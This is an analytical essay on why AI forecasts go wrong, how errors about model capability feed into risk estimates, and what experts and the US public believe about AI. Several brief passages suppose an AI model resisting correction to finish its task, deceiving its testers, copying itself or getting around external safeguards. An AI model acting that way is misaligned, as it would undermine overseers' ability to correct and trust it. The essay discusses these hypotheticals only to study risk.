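In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* (2024), a journalist describes bookmarking confident claims that language models can't do some task, and finding "reasonably often" that a model already can. This is good evidence that sceptics make such mistakes, but it doesn't show how often, because people don't tend to bookmark modest claims that turn out right.

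The State of AI Report, an annual review, has published predictions since 2018 and graded all of them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of the 69 predictions as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Of the ten made in 2025, two came true and five were partly right. The report's writers grade their own predictions, so they may be too generous with "partly right", but they publish a reason for each verdict.

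The forecasters say most misses were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did so by the deadline, although spending later passed that amount. The prediction would count as hype in a list of famous failures, but a reader in 2023 who dismissed the possibility altogether would have been further from the truth.

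Earlier forecasts don't show a consistent bias either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress. A year later, forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Exponential growth bias is a popular explanation for forecasts that are too low. When something grows by a constant percentage, people tend to underestimate how large it will become. If a time horizon of one hour doubles every five months, it reaches 16 hours after 20 months, but someone who expects it to gain an hour every five months will predict five hours.

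The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon look like an example of misjudging compounding. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The median expert then expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030, which would mean doubling about every two and a half to three years after 2026. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months. But the forecasts alone don't show whether the experts misjudged compounding or understood it and expected progress to slow.

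The revenue forecasts suggest a different mistake, which was to expect exponential growth but at too low a rate. Many respondents who explained their reasoning said revenue would double or triple each year. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, nearly five times the correct starting figure.

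A small error in a forecast's yearly growth rate can become a large one over several years because it compounds. Bio Anchors, researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential model of when transformative AI would arrive, assumed that training methods became 30% more efficient each year. A review quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would improve almost fourfold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

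Another proposed cause is the shortage of past cases. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about one relatively easy task, and when the MATH contest opened, forecasters had results from only a few models and methods. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On Lambada, one such benchmark, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That comparison would have made a jump on MATH seem more plausible, but the reader suggested it only after the jump.

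Forecasters also start from old information. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had missed Minerva, a model that had already scored 50%. Some people in the 2025 survey based their forecasts on a SWE-bench score of 55%, although OpenAI had already announced 71.7%. This problem is easier to fix than a bias, because someone can give forecasters the latest scores.

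Memorable failures may mislead experts as they mislead users. In his article, Marcus cites an example of ChatGPT recommending churros, a fried pastry, for use in surgery. Vafa and colleagues found that a wrong answer changes people's expectations more than a right one, but they tested ordinary participants judging existing models. Nobody has shown that the same effect lowered experts' forecasts of future models.

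Some apparent errors come from changes in what counts as success. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but the contest's rules excluded it because human competitors may not use calculators. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories during 2025, so a survey question about it had no answer. The problem is worse for forecasts of artificial general intelligence. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it existed by 2030. The institute's current panel predicts when most of its own members will agree that it exists, under a definition that requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Answers to two such questions can differ by years even if the forecasters agree about the technology.

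An uncontrolled comparison suggests that incentives may improve experts' forecasts. The experts Steinhardt had thought too pessimistic in 2022 had made casual remarks in hallways, while those who did well the next year had made formal forecasts with a little money at stake. He thinks the extra effort helped. But experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be better informed to begin with, and these experts had also seen how badly the first year's forecasts had gone.

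## How does a wrong view of capability become a wrong view of risk?

An estimate of risk combines what a model can do, what the model or its users would try to do, how often safeguards would stop them, and how much damage would follow. Depending on the last three, a mistake about capability can make the estimate ten times too low or hardly change it.

### Multiplying the parts

The expected harm in a year from one kind of misuse is roughly C × A × F × H. C is the chance that a model can do the dangerous task, and A is the chance that somebody then tries to use it that way. F is the chance that safeguards fail to stop them, and H is the harm they would do.

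Suppose C is 50%, A is 20% and F is 10%. The chance of a successful attack is then 1% a year. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Someone who has watched the model fail at simple chemistry and puts C at 5% will get a 0.1% chance and an expected toll of 100 deaths. Because C, A and F are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them makes the result wrong by the same factor.

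How much that error matters depends on the other numbers:

| Case | Yearly risk if C is 5% | Yearly risk if C is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail 10% of the time | 0.1% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail 0.1% of the time | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Safeguards fail 10% of the time, and other causes add 2% | 2.1% | 3% |

With very good safeguards, the estimate is still wrong by a factor of ten, but both figures are small, though they may not be small enough if the harm would be enormous. In the last case, most of the risk has nothing to do with the model, so even badly misjudging the model changes the total by less than a third.

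The parts also affect each other. A more capable model may tempt more people to try an attack and help them get past safeguards, though it may help defenders too. If the person who put C at 5% also halved A and F for the same reason, the estimate would be 0.025%, which is 40 times too low. Someone who underrates the model but overestimates the number of attackers could get the right total because the errors cancel, and still spend money on the wrong safeguard.

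The formula can also describe loss of control, where A becomes the model's own tendency to act against people's wishes. It is a poor fit for what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, because these can build up without anyone attempting anything harmful.

### What biologists and forecasters said

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* puts numbers on some of these parts. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

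Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts meant the 1.5%, their error about capability made their risk estimate five times too low.

Safeguards could make such an error matter much less. Assuming instead that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With those measures in place, someone who failed to notice the new capability would underestimate the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of almost a whole one.

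A later study found the opposite error. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025, including some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete all three tasks. In fact 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could explain. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median forecast of 40%.

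Forecasters had overestimated the group's success about fivefold, but learning this only lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions suggest why the change was so small. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with models succeeded in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These figures nearly match a baseline of 0.2%, for outbreaks that don't depend on novices with chatbots, such as laboratory accidents, plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of novices who succeed, which gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but if they did, most of their original 0.3% estimate was for risks that had little to do with the trial.

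The two studies point in different directions, although the models they tested were released within months of each other. On a written test, a model did as well as top virologists, years earlier than most forecasters had expected. In a laboratory trial, models gave novices no measurable help. Whether someone raised or lowered their estimate of risk would depend on which result they knew. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that a confident answer needs both a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a robust way to test that account. The account matters here because the obstacle could be a lack of advice, which the written test is relevant to, or a lack of practical skill, which the trial measured. An attacker who already had laboratory skills might benefit from a model that didn't help a novice.

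### Why did GPT-4 alarm people who had expected it?

Estimates of risk often jump when a new model comes out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this pattern in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. Many people became more worried about an AI catastrophe after trying GPT-4. That makes sense for anyone the model surprised. But some of them, including Carlsmith, had believed for years that systems like this were coming, and felt the alarm only when they could talk to one.

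He thought this showed a mistake in the earlier estimates. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance that very capable AI will arrive. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it arrived and at 2% if it didn't. Their estimate today should then be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

A person who accepts those numbers but says 5% today is inconsistent. If they held a ticket that paid $100 in a catastrophe (ignoring the difficulty of collecting), they would sell it for $6 now, even though they expect to value it later at either $20 or $2, which averages $11.

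Under this rule, people can still expect to become more worried. If the chance of very capable AI is 80%, today's estimate should be 16.4%. Four times out of five it will later rise by 3.6 points to 20%, and one time in five it will fall by 14.4 points to 2%. A rise is four times as likely as a fall but a quarter of the size, so the expected change is zero.

A person should never see more than a 50% chance that their risk estimate will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 1% thought there was a 30% chance of later reaching 10%, their average future estimate would be at least 3%, so their current estimate should already be at least that high.

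Carlsmith's own estimate failed a similar test. In a 2021 report, he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. That implies a risk of about 8% if the AI arrived (5/65). On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when faced with machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. Soon after publishing the report, he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

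### When should worry jump?

A jump in estimated risk is reasonable when something happens that the person had thought unlikely. In the first biology survey, the median answers were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Anyone who gave both answers must have thought a match at most 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% already comes to 0.3%. When o3 matched the virologists, a fivefold increase in that person's estimate followed from their earlier answers.

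There is little sign that people made that jump. When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. These forecasters were a different group answering a slightly different question, and some may not have known about o3. But people may also overstate how much a result will change their estimates, or find reasons to discount it once it arrives.

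A steady rise in worry can also be consistent. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. They should put their risk of dying at 8%. If they reach the place where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall and find no sign, their estimate should rise to 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may similarly grow slightly more worried for years.

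Suppose that the person who started at 11% tries a very capable model and comes away at 50%. The model's arrival accounts for a rise to 20%, so the other 30 points need another explanation. Perhaps the model deceived its testers, which would be new evidence about how it tends to behave. If nothing of that kind happened, the person had probably never thought through the earlier 20%. In that case, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and adopting the better estimate, without holding it down for the sake of consistency.

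It is harder to decide whether the calm estimate or the frightened one is better. Carlsmith tends to trust the judgement people make up close. A soldier knows what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with an accurate count may not. But he notes that people with a phobia of flying become surer that the plane will crash once they have boarded, and they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match.

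Fear is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to feel it when the danger is real. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model will lead to catastrophe at 11%. They would feel alarmed by the model 90% of the time if it were on course for catastrophe, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Feeling alarmed should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by 1.5, which raises their estimate to about 16%. If they would feel alarmed 90% of the time either way, their estimate should stay at 11%.

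There is good reason to think the second case is common for chatbots. Even ELIZA convinced some users that it was human, and people judge a model's answers poorly when they go by how the answers read. A conversation with GPT-4 could therefore frighten people for reasons that have little to do with what the model can do. People's calm is no more reliable than their fear, because, as Carlsmith notes, they get used to machines quickly, and a feat that once sounded alarming can seem harmless just because it has happened and life feels the same.

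### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make chatbots possible, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Fortune (2023) reported that he told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" about whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once thought this might take up to 50 years and now tentatively said five to 20. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* attributes the change largely to GPT-4 and quotes him as calling the threat to humanity "serious and fairly close".

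The change Hinton described was mostly in C and its date. Such a change can have a large effect on estimated risk by itself. If someone sees a 10% chance of machines outsmarting people within 20 years, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, their estimate of the risk over that period is 2%. Raising the first number to 80% raises the estimate to 16%, even if their view of the machines' goals stays the same.

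Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the other number, A. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he rejects the idea that machines will dominate people "simply because they are smarter", and points out that the most dominant people aren't the smartest. His objection concerns A, so evidence of GPT-4's abilities doesn't rebut it. But a machine could be dangerous without a human desire for power. It might resist correction because correction would interrupt its task, or because a person told it to.

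Hinton was still worried in December 2024, when he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but said that year that it might be only a few years away. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI designs, so his change of mind long outlasted the excitement over one model.

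Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had thought machines would need hundreds of years to come close to human thought. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, he told the host, Amy Jo Kim, that it was "a very traumatic experience" when such core beliefs started collapsing, and that humanity might soon be "left in the dust". Asked how soon, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He wasn't impressed by everything chatbots produced, and mentioned a supposed proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. The speed of progress frightened him more than the current level.

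His change of mind was less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. Two years after the podcast, he told Horgan (2025) in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* that he was still "very frightened". He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and accelerates. In about 1993 he had written an essay asking who "we" would be in 2493. He later changed the year in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

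By Carlsmith's test, all three had better grounds for a jump than Carlsmith himself, because progress had been much faster than they expected. They aren't a fair sample of experts, though, since they became famous examples partly by changing their minds. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) mentions an IEEE Spectrum survey of the views of 22 leading AI experts, only four of whom believed AI could end the world.

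### Is it worse to underrate models or to overrate them?

Samuel Bowman, a language model researcher, argued in 2022 that his colleagues were "underclaiming". To counter hype, they stressed what models couldn't do, often citing failures of older and weaker systems as if current ones shared them. He thought this damaged their credibility when they warned about present harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, and left society less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

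The virology test supports him. Anyone who planned to have safeguards ready by 2030, when most forecasters expected AI to match the experts, would have been about five years late. Underrating a model can also make people less likely to check it, because few people test for an ability they are sure is absent. Grey and Segerie warn that more capable systems create larger-scale risks. For example, an ability to write better code could also help a model copy itself.

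Emily Bender and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper thought overstating what the models can do was the greater danger. Replying to the 2023 letter, they said that its talk of powerful digital minds was hype and that it drew attention away from harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent and the spread of synthetic media. A warning that a product might take over the world also makes the product sound powerful, which helps the companies selling it.

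Gary Marcus, whose predictions about GPT-4 appear in the previous section, signed the letter. But he argued at the time that AI risk isn't the same as the risk from superintelligence, because an unreliable system can do great damage if enough people use it.

Overrating a model can cause such accidents as well as distort estimates of them. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 2% are wrong. If users catch 99% of the 20,000 mistakes, 200 get through. If they come to trust the model more and catch only 90%, 2,000 get through, although the model hasn't changed. Checking by users is one of the safeguards in the formula, so a false belief about C raises F.

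Bowman's side can reply that a claim isn't false just because a seller benefits from it. Suspicion of a commercial motive also fits some speakers badly, since Hinton gave up a senior job at Google so that he could warn about the risks. Bender's side can answer that, whatever Hinton's motives, attention and money are limited, and laws written for imagined machines may do nothing for a person wrongly rejected for a job by an existing system.

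The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what people should do. The remedy for both errors is to report what a named system does, how often, and under which conditions. They disagree mainly about which harms deserve attention first, and better measurements of capability can't settle that on their own.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think both camps pay too much attention to capability. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful tools, rather than as the separate species that both utopian and dystopian visions tend to make it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

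Their argument rests on the gap between a new ability and its effects. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, illustrates their stages with law. Building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage takes time and can fail. Laws, budgets and habits slow the process, and a smarter model doesn't remove them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the enormous costs. It also says that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models almost a year after the first ones came out.

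Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Governments, firms and users therefore have many chances to intervene, however fast AI progresses. For the same reason, a new model should hardly change anyone's view. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 won them supporters, because they had never assumed that progress would stall. They say a breakthrough shouldn't lose them supporters either.

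This seriously challenges Bowman and Hinton. If most of the delay and protection lie outside the model, a large error in C may change little over the next few years. The Active Site trial fits this, since models that did well on paper didn't get novices past the difficulties of laboratory work.

Critics doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and asks what would be left for them if machines took over that too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how slowly jobs will change, but that the more important question is whether AI will alter what it means to be human.

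Misuse is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Slow adoption limits a model's effects across a whole economy, but one attacker doesn't have to wait for law firms or hospitals to change their procedures. A model can also do damage inside the company building or testing it, before anyone sells it. Narayanan and Kapoor could call that deployment too, but much less time would then pass between developing an ability and facing its risks.

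They answer that people can control AI systems with safeguards outside the model, even if its goals are imperfect, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. Whether that holds depends on how well the system can get around those safeguards, so the argument again depends on capability. They partly accept this. They plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields, which they describe as necessary for major effects but not always sufficient.

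Bender and Marcus would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that decisions about deployment matter most, but could object that calling AI "normal" sounds too calm. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't mean that nothing needs doing. They note that the harms of AI companions took most observers by surprise, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, hadn't materialised when they wrote. Knowing more about what the models could do wouldn't necessarily have prevented either mistake.

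### Does a dangerous system have to understand anything?

People who regard models as stochastic parrots often find talk of catastrophe absurd, because they think a system that only rearranges words can't plot against anyone. Hofstadter disagrees that models only rearrange words. He told Kim that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. A program he wrote in the 1960s put words into sentences at random, so its words meant nothing. He thinks chatbots now use words coherently enough that he has to grant that their words have some meaning, and so that they think to some degree.

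Hofstadter's own earlier ideas are a warning against deciding in advance what a capable machine must contain. Aaronson (2026) points out in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that many readers of Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* concluded that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. Yet AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, without anyone having had to build self-reference into them. Hofstadter also told Kim that he would never have expected deep thought from a network whose signals run in only one direction.

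According to The Decoder, Hofstadter warned readers of *The Atlantic* in July 2023 not to treat systems that have never experienced the world outside text as reliable authorities on it. He argued that if enough people made that mistake, it would undermine "the very nature of truth" on which society depends. This fear is close to Bender's. It is also compatible with Hofstadter's fear that machines will soon surpass us, because the first is about people trusting today's models too much and the second is about what later models will be able to do.

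Understanding isn't part of the formula, so it can affect risk only by changing one of the parts. It hardly affects the risk of misuse, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers works whether or not the model that wrote it understood anything. A lack of understanding does raise the risk of accidents if it leads to mistakes that users don't expect.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for loss of control. To keep outwitting people who were trying to stop it, a system would have to cope with situations unlike anything in its training, and a system without understanding might fail there even if it had passed every test. This argument depends on how far abilities carry over to new problems, which researchers can test without first agreeing on what understanding is.

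## What does the public believe about AI's abilities and dangers?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and more expect it to harm society than to help it. But surveys of worry can't show how capable people think AI is, because many people who seldom trust what AI tells them also expect it to take jobs.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February. About half (49%) said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, including 24% who used them daily. Asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. Respondents were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly,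 and 2% said too slowly.

In an AP-NORC poll in the autumn, almost the same share, 64%, said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want that without thinking that loss of control is likely.

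The public has become more worried about AI. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

How pessimistic the public looks depends partly on the answers a pollster offers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

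| Poll (2026) | Question | Bad | Good | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Effect on society now | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

A headline could accurately say that either 40% or 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, depending on the poll. Pew let people answer that AI would do equal good and harm, and 31% did, while the ABC poll recorded hardly anyone in the middle. The choice of answers may not explain the whole gap, because the polls also asked about different periods.

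Surveys disagree about how many people use large language models. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey of 1,505 adults, conducted from 14 to 18 May, in which 65% said they had used one in the past week. Three months earlier, only 49% had told Pew that they ever used a chatbot. The two surveys found similar use of ChatGPT (43% in Elon's and 44% in Pew's) but not of Gemini (38% and 24%). Some people may have counted reading the AI summaries above Google's search results as using Gemini.

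### How capable do people think AI is?

Among the 1,163 users in the Elon survey, 56% considered AI models smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. But "smarter" could mean that a model knows more facts, writes better or reasons better, so we can't tell from the answer which tasks people would give it.

People are much more doubtful about AI's reliability. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. Yet 51% used AI for research, so at least 27% did so without usually trusting it. This can be sensible if they check the answers. Two-thirds of users in Elon's survey said they compared answers with other sources, but neither survey tested how well people check.

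Expectations of future models vary even more. In Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* (2023), the median American expected "general intelligence" within two years but "human-level AI" within five. People often use the two terms for much the same thing, so many respondents probably had no settled idea of what either meant. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that only 28.4% of the Swedish public expected artificial general intelligence at all. The paper raises the concern that governments may invest too little in long-term safety if the public thinks such developments are unlikely.

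### Do people who think less of AI worry less?

People who underrate AI might worry less about it because they don't think it can do much damage. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people how capable they think AI is and how worried they are, then compare their beliefs with what models can do. None of these surveys measured all three, but a few relate respondents' worry to some belief they hold about AI.

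*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found a link in the opposite direction. It used a statistical model to analyse a survey that included questions about EU regulation. The model estimated that people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier had a 23.3% chance of being highly concerned, compared with 63.9% for those who rejected its usefulness.

But a person who doubts that AI will make life easier may still think it is capable. A translator may expect AI to make life harder because it translates well. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Fear may make people unwilling to credit AI with any benefits, or distrust of AI companies may make them both less hopeful and more afraid.

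A September poll of 2,051 adults fits the expected pattern better. People who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). AI presumably has to do some work reasonably well before it can take many jobs, so these people probably did not dismiss its abilities altogether.

Younger adults are more likely than older adults both to use ChatGPT and to expect AI to harm society. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Among people under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

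These figures compare age groups rather than users and non-users, so they don't show that using AI makes people worry. In an invented example, 70% of younger people use chatbots, and 45% of these users and 55% of the non-users expect harm, so 48% of younger people expect harm overall. Among older people, 30% use chatbots, and 30% of these users and 40% of the non-users expect harm, so the overall figure is 37%. Both totals match Pew's, yet users are less worried than non-users in each age group.

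Younger people may worry more for reasons unrelated to their own use, such as having longer careers ahead of them. A May poll of 2,064 adults gives some reason to doubt the career explanation. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that most people of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people were less likely to expect this.

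### How AI can seem both overrated and dangerous

Many respondents to Quinnipiac's poll both had little trust in AI and worried about it. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of the poll's 1,397 respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Since 76% seldom or only sometimes trusted AI's information, at least 46% must have held both views (76 + 70 − 100). In Sweden, 40.9% expected AI to cause mass unemployment, 12.5 percentage points more than the share who expected general intelligence. At least 12.5% must therefore have expected mass unemployment without general intelligence.

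A person can consistently think that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do and still expect those products to cause harm. An employer might replace a customer-service team with a chatbot that gives worse answers, if it saves enough money, and someone spreading misinformation doesn't need a model that gets its facts right. YouGov (2026) found in February that a majority of Americans had little trust in AI, a majority thought companies were investing too much in it, and most expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

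Distrust of AI companies can also raise someone's estimate of risk without changing their view of the models. In the formula from the previous section, it raises their estimate of the chance that safeguards will fail. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Large majorities in the May CBS News poll thought companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers.

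People may also find AI useful themselves but expect it to harm others. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. In Elon's survey, 42% of users said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse, yet 55% of all adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. The users may be right about themselves, or they may have missed a decline, much as the developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that they were working more slowly with AI.

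People may not form all these opinions separately. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, asked people about 16 concerns about AI, such as job losses and plagiarism. One underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers, so people who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others. That factor could be a reasoned belief, such as distrust of AI companies, or just a general feeling about AI. If it is a feeling, a person's answer about a particular danger may be a poor guide to what they think a model can do.

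### Experts and the public

Whether experts worry less than the public depends on which experts a pollster asks and what they are asked. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, compares the two groups using data that Pew collected in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew's original report, found that the groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but that both wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation. The comparison is now two years old and depends on Pew's definition of an expert. The public's side of it is probably out of date, because in Quinnipiac's polls the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in one year, to 55%.

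Experts also disagree with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether people could deal with a dangerous system by just turning it off. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, 41% thought this would work, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. A survey made up mostly of experts less familiar with the term would therefore make experts look less worried. Studying safety may make people more worried, but people who were already worried are also more likely to study it.

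Experts don't agree on which danger matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose their three main concerns for the period to 2030 from a list of 24. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. In the ABC poll, 73% of the public saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The public's percentages are much higher partly because people could call every risk high, while the experts had only three choices. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5% on average. The comparison shows little more than that cyberattacks ranked near the top for both groups.

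### Does new information change people's minds?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They surveyed 815 Americans before and after a reading task. Most read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written either with human terms, such as "how they think", or without them. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

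Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, which did change some of their views. Their view of AI's overall impact became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 to 1. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, so this is overwhelming evidence that views changed, but it doesn't measure by how much. Participants also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, though the evidence for this is weaker, partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed people's minds about the possibility of humans losing control of AI.

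A live argument may change opinions more, at least among newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Kestin presented counterarguments on stage. The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject and fell by 4 points among ten people who called themselves experts, eight of whom didn't change their answer.

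The result is weak evidence about the public. About 180 people attended, and they had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no comparison group, some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker co-authored the study. The audience's median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a similar 2023 survey, although that survey didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development.

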